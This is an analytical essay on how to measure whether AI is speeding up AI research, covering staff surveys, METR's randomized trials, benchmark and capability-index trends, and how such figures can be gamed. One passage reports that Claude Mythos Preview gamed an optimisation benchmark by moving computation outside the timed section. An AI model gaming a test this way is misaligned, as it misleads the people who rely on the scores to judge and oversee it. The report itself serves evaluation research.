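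In March 2026, 130 research staff reported that their output with Claude Mythos Preview was 4x what it would be with no AI. The poll's wording excluded optional projects but not optional work within a project, such as unnecessary charts. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about such distinctions.

Survey answers can also change after follow-up discussion with respondents. In a separate survey of 18 staff, Anthropic asked whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had clarified the question with respondents, as they did for its previous model. METR pointed out that Anthropic's February judgement about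 Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a similar survey of 16 staff.

### Speed and value

In a May note, METR (2026) named the different quantities people might mean by AI speedup. "Uplift on new tasks" is how much longer today's mix of work would take without AI, and "uplift on old tasks" is the same comparison for the mix people chose before they had AI. For the researcher whose coding became 10 times faster, uplift was 5.5x on new tasks and 1.8x on old tasks.

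The gain in value normally lies between the estimates based on the old and new mixes of tasks. The old mix leaves out the benefit of moving time to whatever AI does well, while the new mix includes work that wouldn't have seemed worth doing by hand. This assumes that people choose their work sensibly. Someone who wrongly believes that AI greatly speeds up report writing may write more reports and produce less value than before.

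Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) discuss "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to the note. People do these tasks only because AI has made them quick, and the uplift on new tasks is far greater than the gain in value. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the speedup is 3.9x, although AI didn't speed up the other 36 hours of work.

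The answers to METR's survey of 349 technical workers fit this pattern. Respondents reported a median gain of 3x in speed but between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on the question's wording. If Anthropic's research staff were describing speed when they reported 4x, the same ratios would put their gain in value between 1.9x and 2.7x.

METR asked about value in three ways: how many months respondents would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and third answers should match, since someone who would need two months to do one month's work without AI would produce half as much in a month. They differed noticeably, which suggests that people find these questions hard to answer.

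On one of these questions, respondents estimated their gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The rise may be more reliable than the levels, although the 2025 figure depends on memory. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had estimated such gains in the past, or because they had overreacted to those past errors. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

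The sample wasn't representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Developers can avoid that problem by surveying a random sample of their own staff. METR also advises them to define the question more carefully and to ask managers or people who study productivity, who may be better able to judge how much more valuable the work has become.

### METR's randomized trials

METR's caution about surveys comes largely from a trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

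METR (2025) worried that people would take this to mean AI tools aren't useful in general. The programmers knew their projects very well, and AI did worse in large codebases where much of the necessary knowledge wasn't written down. Anthropic noted that its staff tended not to delegate that kind of work. The study also used tools from early 2025, which are long out of date.

The gap between belief and measurement is more relevant to today's surveys. The programmers thought tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the real figure was 119%, about 1.5 times what they believed. If Anthropic's research staff were wrong by the same factor, their 4x speedup would really be about 2.7x. If they were wrong by the same 39 percentage points, their work would take 64% of the original time rather than 25%, and the speedup would be about 1.6x. There is little reason to prefer either correction,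 and people may have become better judges as they gained experience with agents.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
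| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Neither of the newer estimates clearly differs from no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

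Even a few missing tasks can hide a large speedup. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. If a programmer had one such task and nine others that take 5 hours each with or without AI, all ten would take 65 hours by hand and 47 with AI, a speedup of about 1.4x. If the programmer held back the 20-hour task, the trial would show no speedup.

Some participants also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the ones they completed would make working without AI seem faster than it is. Agents that run in the background also made task times harder to measure, because people worked on something else while they waited. If a programmer supervises three agents for three hours and finishes three tasks, each task could be counted as taking one hour or three.

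These problems mostly push the estimate down, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher. The programmers were also working on open-source software, which leaves out much of what AI researchers do.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic runs the same test on each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

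| Who did the task | Average speedup of the code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52x |
| A skilled person, given four to eight hours | about 4x |

Because the task stays the same, these scores are good evidence that the models have improved at this kind of work. But 52x is the speed of the finished program relative to the original. If the original took an hour to run, a 3x speedup would cut that to 20 minutes and a 52x speedup to just over a minute, so going from 3x to 52x would save only about 19 more minutes per run.

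The multiple also depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Engineers have already optimised the code that trains a developer's main models, so there is much less time left to save. If a model did double that code's speed, the effect would be like having more training chips, and it wouldn't help anyone choose or interpret an experiment.

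To calculate a task speedup from this test, a developer would compare how long a person and a model take to reach the same result. If Claude could reach a 4x result in half an hour, it would be 8 to 16 times as fast as a skilled person on this task. That speedup would apply only to jobs with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

A related test shows that a program's speedup is not proportional to the human effort needed to achieve it. Anthropic asks models to optimise a kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a chip. It estimates that a person could make the program 4 times faster in an hour, 200 times faster in eight hours and 300 times faster in 40. Going from 200x to 300x therefore takes four times as long as reaching 200x. The best run by Mythos Preview reached 399x, which corresponds to somewhat more than a week of one person's work.

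Recent models pass nearly all of the human thresholds in this set of tests, so the tests can no longer show that a model falls short of those thresholds. The scores also need checking because, on the training-code task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. Anthropic excluded runs with such problems from the scores.

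### Estimating the missing hours from logs

METR (2026) tried an easier way to estimate how long real work would take without AI, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. A model read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent and got factors from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

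METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds. It checked 34 of the model's estimates against human ones and found that most were too long, typically by no more than a factor of two or three. The staff also gave lower figures when asked about their own speedups. For one person, about 47% of the estimated hours went to work that wouldn't have happened without AI. If that person's speedup factor had been 4x, leaving out the value of that work would cut it to about 2.1x.

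The time people spent is also uncertain. METR counted only ten-minute windows in which the person typed a message, so half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing could add nothing to the total. Leaving out this time makes the speedup seem larger.

The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. METR notes that its trials, in which people finished one task at a time, could miss the benefit of running several agents at once.

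### What a trial inside a developer would need

A developer could run a better trial than METR's because it can assign its own staff instead of relying on volunteers, and it can check its logs to see whether they really stopped using AI. Chan and colleagues warn that trials take much more effort than surveys.

The developer would first have to decide whether to assign AI by task, person or team.

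| Unit | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Many comparisons from a few people | Staff can hold back tasks that suit AI, and parallel agents make hours hard to record |
| Person | Includes changes in what people choose to work on | Colleagues who have AI can help those who don't |
| Team | Includes shared agents and new ways of organising the work | A developer has few similar teams |

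A trial that assigns whole teams to work with or without AI comes closest to measuring the speedup of research. If results from similar teams have a standard deviation of about 40%, the trial would need about 28 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% gain, but only about four in each to detect a doubling. Having each team work for a while with AI and a while without would reduce these numbers, because results vary less within a team than between teams.

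A trial also has to last long enough for people to get used to working without AI. METR suggests short, intensive trials with higher pay, which should make people more willing to follow the rules. But a researcher who hasn't written code for five months would spend much of a one-week trial relearning how, and could postpone every task that suits AI until the trial ended. Eight weeks, with the first two left out of the results, might be enough for teams whose experiments take a week or two.

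A trial that compares teams with and without AI should measure an outcome the developer wants regardless of who produced it. For example, each team could get the same number of chips and look for ways to train a small model with less compute. The chips that run a team's agents should count toward that number. The developer would compare how much compute the teams' methods save and test the best ones at a larger scale. Counting code or experiments instead would give the teams with AI credit for optional work. If results have no natural score, experts could rate them without knowing which teams had AI.

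Withholding AI for a trial may reduce research output less than developers fear. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers takes AI away from 50 of them for eight weeks. If AI doubles their output, the company loses the equivalent of 200 researcher-weeks out of 52,000 that year, or about 0.4%. If AI quadruples it, the loss is about 0.6%. The loss would be much larger if one of the teams delayed the next model, so a developer would probably exempt teams with urgent work. The results would then be weak evidence about those teams, which may use AI differently.

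An easier option is to give the comparison group an older model instead of no AI. Staff would object less, and the company could repeat the trial with each new model. But this measures only how much the latest model adds over the older one, not the total speedup from AI.

Trials could also make survey answers more reliable. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to. METR suggests actually removing some respondents' access. A developer could ask staff how large a bonus they would want for a month without AI, then pick some at random, pay them and remove their access. The developer would learn how much staff value the tools when their answers have consequences, and could compare the work of those who lost access with everyone else's.

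Even a good trial wouldn't measure M for the whole company. Teams without AI would still use software and datasets that their colleagues had built with it, so the trial would understate the total effect. But it would overstate the effect if teams with AI tended to pursue the same ideas, because two teams that each find the same improvement in half the usual time add only one improvement to the next model.

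## Checking claims against the rate of AI progress

If AI makes research much faster, a developer's models should improve faster than its growth in computing power can explain. Unlike a trial, this check covers the whole company, and a claim that fails it is hard to believe. If a company's research had been four times as fast for two years, its models would be very unlikely to keep improving at the old rate. But the check works much better for large speedups than for small ones, and faster improvement doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

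### Estimating algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the part of AI progress that doesn't come from larger training runs. Researchers usually measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year.

The most direct method is to look for models that match an older model's score with less compute. Ho and colleagues tried this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and found yearly compute reductions from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. They consider the method quite unreliable because they had so little data. Converting short gaps into yearly rates can also give absurd results. If a model needs a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier, the yearly reduction comes out at 5^12, or more than 200 million. The paper also estimates how much models improve at a fixed amount of compute, and those estimates differ by a factor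 of 16.

Another method is to fit a curve that predicts many models' scores from their training compute and release date. The effect of release date then shows how much models improve with compute held fixed. The effects of date and compute are hard to separate because later models tend to use more compute.

The answer depends heavily on how much of the improvement the curve assigns to compute. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 15 points a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1x a year. The table shows how much of the improvement these two figures leave to algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

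| Points added by tripling compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.5x | 2.6x |
| 5 | 27x | 6.6x |
| 4 | 62x | 15x |

Cunningham and colleagues used 7 points per tripling. Lowering that to 4 makes estimated algorithmic progress almost six times as fast, even though the models improved at the same rate.

The published estimates vary about as widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.83x reduction per year. One more recent estimate is about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x, and another is 16x to 60x a year.

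Estimates disagree partly because they count different things. An estimate that covers only pre-training omits the gains from later stages of training. Estimates based on small models that match older, larger ones tend to be high, because developers often train small models on text generated by large ones, and the compute counted for the small model doesn't include the compute used for the large one.

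Gundlach and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the value of some innovations depends on the size of the training run. By their extrapolation, two such innovations could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data (known as Chinchilla scaling). Compute grew at a steady rate over these years, so the gains from both would have grown steadily too, even without a steady supply of new ideas.

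In the experiments that Anson Ho described, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3x to 26x when the training run became 30 times larger. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, a 4.1x yearly increase in compute would multiply it by 1.8 every year. A researcher who measured progress against the LSTM would then record 1.8x of algorithmic progress a year from the single switch to the Transformer, and this gain would disappear if the researcher used the Transformer as the reference point instead.

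Subtracting the growth in compute may not remove all of its effects, which complicates the outcome check. If a developer started to scale its training runs faster, its existing methods would also seem to improve faster.

### What a developer can measure internally

A developer knows exactly how much compute its own models used, while outsiders have to guess for most frontier models. The developer can also rerun its old training recipes, which are the model designs, data and settings it used for earlier models.

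Suppose a developer trains small models with its recipes from January 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and gives them all the same test. The January 2026 recipe needs a quarter of the compute that the January 2025 recipe needs to reach a given score. If the July recipe cuts the compute to a quarter again, the developer has made a year's worth of progress in six months. If it only halves the compute, the pace hasn't changed. Running each recipe at three or four model sizes would show whether the savings grow with scale.

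This comparison removes the effects of newer chips and bigger training runs, and it doesn't require the developer to release anything. It works best for pre-training, because the results of reinforcement learning often depend on how good the model already is, and a method that greatly improves a large model may not help a small one. The comparison also can't separate improvements that agents helped to find from those due to extra staff. To tell them apart, the developer would need to record how each method in the new recipe was found.

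Anthropic evidently keeps some data of this kind. According to Thezvi, the information Anthropic gave METR included the history of its algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, improvements in data efficiency and how fully it uses its chips, and records that attribute progress to particular staff.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models pass nearly all of it. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Todd counts 37 benchmarks in Epoch AI's version in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

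The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. In a common form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, s measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

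The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are poor at distinguishing between models. With the same s, a model 30 points above the difficulty scores about 95% and one 40 points above it scores about 98%. On a 200-question test, that 10-point difference in ability changes only six answers, so a few faulty questions could hide it. Near the middle of the scale, the same difference would change 46 answers.

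Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, often called the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic combines these with Epoch AI's public data, but few models and benchmarks appear in both sets, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

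Anthropic introduced the AECI as a test for acceleration in April 2026, in the system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen model and another from that model on, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means that scores rose faster from the chosen model on.

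| Model at which the trend is split | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three ratios are well above 1, but they aren't independent, because they all depend on Mythos Preview's score. That score was also unusually uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. The 4.28 ratio deserves the least weight, because Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview. Over such a short gap, an error of 3 points in Mythos Preview's score would change the later slope by roughly 18 points a year.

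Anthropic accepted that the bend was real but attributed it to advances by human researchers rather than to AI. The timing gives this some support, because the slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview and so can't include any help from the finished model. Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, doubts that AI sped up any researcher at a frontier developer before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. If he is right, AI had only a few months to affect Mythos Preview.

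The jump could also have come from a larger model. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online essay about Mythos Preview, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier above Opus. Its author speculates that training used about 10^27 operations, roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend in compute would predict, though this may still have been more than usual for Anthropic. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic may also optimise its models more for its own benchmarks, which would inflate their AECI scores compared with independent tests.

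Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, fits the explanation based on size. Anthropic placed it 1.0 point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead. If better methods alone had produced the jump, Opus 4.7 should have benefited somewhat too, but it may have started training before all of those methods were ready.

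### What later system cards concluded

The next few cards gave little new evidence of a bend. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 placed that model below the company's existing frontier, so it couldn't extend the trend of the best scores. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 5* that models had saturated the company's tests of autonomy and that Anthropic's judgement now rested on "vibes".

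Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that internal measures show no lasting doubling of the company's pace that it can attribute to AI. It also describes the model as far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

This finding, which is easy to misread as "no acceleration", would still be true if progress were 1.8 times as fast, if it had doubled for only two months, or if it had doubled and AI had caused only half of the increase. According to thezvi, the estimate behind the finding was a speedup of at least 1.5x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7x.

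Anthropic was already close to the threshold in August, when its public risk report put the speedup of its research at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also called a true figure above 2 "plausible". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

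A yes-or-no answer leaves out most of this. Each card could instead give the estimated acceleration, its range and the share that Anthropic attributes to AI. Readers would then have seen the estimate approach 2 over several months.

### How large a speedup would show up

Suppose the best ECI score normally rises 15 points a year, or 7.5 in six months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the score rises 15 points in six months, 7.5 more than expected. If progress becomes 1.2 times as fast, it rises 9 points, 1.5 more than expected.

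A surplus of 7.5 points would be hard to miss, but one of 1.5 points could easily be confused with noise. Re-estimation alone changed Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 points between two editions of the index. Opus 4.7 exceeded the old trend by 1.0 point, which Anthropic treated as within the margin of error.

If a surplus has to reach 4 points to be convincing, the time needed to detect a speedup looks like this:

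| Overall pace of progress | Extra points a year | Time to reach 4 extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 3 | 16 months |
| 1.5x | 7.5 | 6 months |
| 2x | 15 | 3 months |

These are speedups in overall progress, including progress from compute. If compute supplies half of progress and keeps growing on trend, an M of 1.2 makes overall progress only 1.1 times as fast, and the surplus would take well over two years to reach 4 points. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, thezvi reports. Even if he meant overall progress, that speedup would have added only about 1 to 2 points in six months.

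A straight trend is good evidence against a claim that progress has been twice as fast for a year, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI has made research 10% or 20% faster.

### Other causes of a bend

Compute and staff have been growing quickly for years, so the old trend already includes their steady growth, and they would change it only if their growth rate changed. For compute alone to raise Anthropic's old slope of 13.6 points a year by a factor of 1.9, its training compute would have to grow about 28x a year instead of 4.1x, assuming each tripling of compute adds 7 points. That is much faster growth than the company's spending suggests, and METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

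However, compute for one stage of training can grow much faster than the total. Popst argues that developers may be scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, which would make the acceleration temporary. For example, if reinforcement learning used 1% of a developer's training compute and the developer increased it tenfold, total compute would rise by only 9%, but the models might improve a lot. After another tenfold increase, reinforcement learning would use about as much compute as all other training combined, and further increases would be expensive.

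Popst also points out that the ECI began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI started to help researchers with code. Something other than AI therefore caused the 2024 acceleration, and something similar could also cause a later one.

A slow baseline raises the ratio just as fast recent progress does. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period before October 2025, and it acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae reports. If the normal slope were 18 points a year but Anthropic's baseline slope was only 14, a recent slope of 27 would give a ratio of 1.9x instead of 1.5x. METR's estimate also ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included other developers' models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

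The benchmarks may exaggerate progress because they mostly contain tasks with easily checked answers, which developers can train models on directly. If agents mainly help with that kind of training, benchmark scores could rise twice as fast while the models' usefulness on open-ended work rises much more slowly.

### Delays and unreleased models

A real speedup is also harder to see because research takes months to reach a released model. If research became twice as fast on 1 January and each finding took six months to reach the public, models released by 1 September would reflect only two months of faster research, or about 2.5 extra ECI points. For the same reason, a score published this autumn is weak evidence of how much the newest agents are contributing.

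Developers also keep their best models private for a while. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, which The Indian Express lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Thezvi writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

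Adding unreleased models can bias the comparison. If recent internal models are dated by the end of training, while older models are mainly public ones dated by release, the recent models will seem to arrive sooner. With a typical delay of three months between the end of training and release, and a trend of 15 points a year, this would have the same effect as adding nearly 4 points to the recent scores. A developer can avoid the problem by dating every model by the end of its training. It should also include unreleased models from earlier years, as METR did with at least one from 2022.

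Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Announcements*, so outsiders can now test models newer than the public ones METR used for comparison. A few more releases would let them check whether the internal gains carry over to independent benchmarks.

### Has the rate kept climbing?

In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the rate of AI progress hasn't kept climbing. If better AI were making research faster and faster, the progress curve should keep getting steeper. One increase in the slope followed by a straight line looks more like the result of a lasting change in methods or spending.

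Epoch AI's figures fit this argument fairly well. The best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year up to the end of 2025. Using data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate hadn't increased, even though developers used agents far more in 2026 than in 2025. Naam also reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

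A comparison of two models gives a similar answer. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. A steady gain of 15 points a year would have produced a score of about 166. If the pace had risen gradually from 1x to 1.5x over that period, the score would have been about 170. Astra's score is 3 points below that, which isn't conclusive but counts against a large acceleration across the field.

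One reply is that a straight line on the ECI already represents exponential growth in effective compute, and AI may be what keeps the line straight if ideas get harder to find. This could well be true, but it is hard to test because nobody knows how much the line would have flattened without AI. A stronger reply is that research takes time to reach released models. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February and 26% in August, so most of the effect of that change couldn't have reached public models by September.

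The best evidence against Naam's view came two months later, when METR reported its 1.9x figure for Anthropic with the unreleased models included. This doesn't completely refute Naam, because he was arguing about the whole field, and Anthropic could have sped up by catching up with its competitors. The figure drops to 1.4x with other developers' models included, which suggests that Anthropic accelerated more than the field did.

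Todd, writing after Mythos Preview, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. He also looked outside the benchmarks at the price of renting compute, which might be trending up. The price would rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip would then do more valuable work, but it would also rise if demand from ordinary customers grew.

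The next year of releases should be more informative than the last. If the best public score keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will be about 182 in September 2027. At 1.5 times that pace it will be close to 190, and at twice the pace about 197. Re-estimating the scores can't easily obscure differences that large if enough benchmarks are still hard enough to test models at that level.

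## How the figures can be gamed or misreported

Benchmark trends can expose a wildly exaggerated speedup, but most other figures on AI-driven research come from developers' own records. A report of eight agent-workdays per human workday, for example, could be misleading for three reasons. Staff may have left agents running overnight to look like keen users. The company may have chosen a definition that includes the hours agents spend waiting. Or someone may have added hours that appear in no log. Managers can discourage overnight running by changing how they treat the figure, readers can allow for waiting time if the definition is published, and auditors and courts have to deal with invented hours.

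### Goodhart's law and the multitask problem

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples here are invented.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from AI research |
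|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks good luck | A company showcases the team with the largest measured speedup. If half of the variation between teams is noise, a team measured at 40 points above average is probably only about 20 above it |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it | Researchers who run four agents finish more than those who run one, but with 60 agents nobody reads the results |
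| Causal | The measure and the goal share a cause, so raising the measure doesn't help the goal | Teams with good ideas run many experiments, but ordering a team to run more doesn't give it better ideas |
| Adversarial | People who know the measure find ways to raise it | Engineers split one change into six |

Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves gaming. Even if a developer's staff are honest, its experiment count could become less informative once the developer makes it a target.

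Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related difficulty, the multitask problem, in 1991. When a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher three hours to set up and two hours to check, so she can complete eight in a 40-hour week. If her bonus depends on the number of experiments and nobody records the checking, she can skip it and complete 13. If a third of the unchecked results are wrong, her team has about nine sound results but doesn't know which ones they are.

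Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage than by rewarding the parts it can count.

### Staff who inflate their AI use

The clearest documented cases of gaming come from companies that tracked how much their staff used AI. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week and ranked token use on internal leaderboards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily*. Employees told the Financial Times that some colleagues were giving the in-house agent platform MeshClaw unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. This practice is known as "tokenmaxxing".

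IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* notes that Amazon had said token counts wouldn't affect performance evaluations. So keeping a figure out of pay decisions may not be enough to prevent gaming if staff can still see a ranking or doubt the promise.

Fortune (2026) reported that an employee at Meta, rather than management, built a leaderboard that tracked token use by the company's more than 85,000 staff. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend".

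The Pragmatic Engineer (2026) reports that Salesforce recently set minimum spending targets for engineers of $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. A widget on the engineer's screen showed current spending against the target, and staff could look up what any colleague had spent. The newsletter also describes a new hire at another company who prototyped features with no intention of shipping them and used an agent even when writing the code by hand was faster, which raised token use while slowing the work.

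These accounts rely heavily on what staff told journalists, so the number of wasted tokens is hard to estimate. IBM, which sells AI software, says companies have generally moved away from such policies.

The choice of average affects how easily staff can distort a published figure. Suppose 1,000 researchers spend an average of $3,200 a day on agents, and 20 of them each start wasting an extra $50,000 a day. The mean rises by almost a third, but the median, which OpenAI reports, hardly changes. A compulsory minimum set above the current median would raise the median a lot without affecting the heaviest users.

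### Pressure in both directions

Developers have reasons to want both high and low figures. A high figure can persuade investors that the company is getting ahead of its competitors and attract researchers who want to work with the best tools. A low figure can keep the company below a threshold in its own safety policy or make new regulation seem less urgent.

Anthropic faced several of these pressures at once this autumn. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that when METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever, and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. A high figure supports both the listing and the case for a slowdown, but it also puts the company closer to its own threshold. METR reached the estimate independently, so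 the timing isn't evidence that Anthropic inflated it.

An agreement to slow down could quickly change which figure a company prefers to report. Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if developers coordinate on the pace of progress. That might be because AI is actually doing less of the research, but if the agreement capped the share of work that AI leads, each developer would also have a reason to rate borderline tasks at level 3 instead of 4.

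Companies can have an incentive to exaggerate their use of AI and still use it heavily. Toner and colleagues write that private conversations, including some at their 2025 workshop, confirmed that heavy use of AI tools at frontier companies was real and not just marketing.

A developer can also satisfy both investors and regulators without lying, by choosing which true figures to give each. For example, its AI might write 85% of its merged code, lead 25% of its research tasks, collaborate on another 65% and complete none by itself. Its researchers might say AI has quadrupled their output, while the developer's best estimate of M, the progress multiplier, is 1.4. The developer could tell investors that AI writes 85% of its code, plays a substantial part in 90% of its research and, according to its researchers, has quadrupled their output. It could tell a regulator that people still direct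 or do three quarters of the research, that AI completes none of it alone, and that, by the developer's best estimate, progress is less than 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI.

News coverage of Anthropic's index differed in much the same way. Ghaffary wrote that Claude drives more than a quarter of the company's research, while Business Today emphasised that Claude hadn't reached full autonomy in any area measured. People can also accidentally change what a figure means when they repeat it. Ghaffary's article says that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", but Anthropic's figures cover safety research in general.

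### Ways to change each figure

A developer can raise or lower most of these measures without changing its research. The last column gives a second figure that would help readers notice this.

| Measure | To raise it | To lower it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | Split large changes | Combine small ones | Median lines per change |
| Lines of code | Add unnecessary tests and comments | Exclude test code | Lines by type of file |
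| Agent-workdays | Leave idle agents open | Count only active time | Tokens per agent-hour |
| Agent use per researcher | Count only people who run experiments | Count all research staff | Headcount under both definitions |
| Share of work AI leads | Divide AI-led work into more categories | Merge those categories | The share under the old categories |
| Share of agent actions monitored | Move unmonitored agents to a platform outside the count | Include test systems that need no monitoring | Share of all agent compute that the count covers |
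| Success rate | Leave out tasks with unclear outcomes | Count abandoned attempts as failures | Number of tasks left out |
| Safety's share of compute | Report a week with few large training runs | Report a week with many | Every week of the year |

Counting idle time can have a large effect on the figure. If each researcher left one agent open for the 16 hours a day they weren't working, counting that time would add two agent-workdays per person, almost two thirds of the 3.1 that OpenAI reported for August.

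A company could raise its figure for daily agent-workdays per researcher by half by narrowing the definition of "researcher". Suppose its research organisation of 1,000 people runs 5,000 agent-workdays a day, and the 600 people who run experiments account for 4,500 of them. The company could report 5 per researcher by counting everyone in the organisation, or 7.5 by counting only the experimenters.

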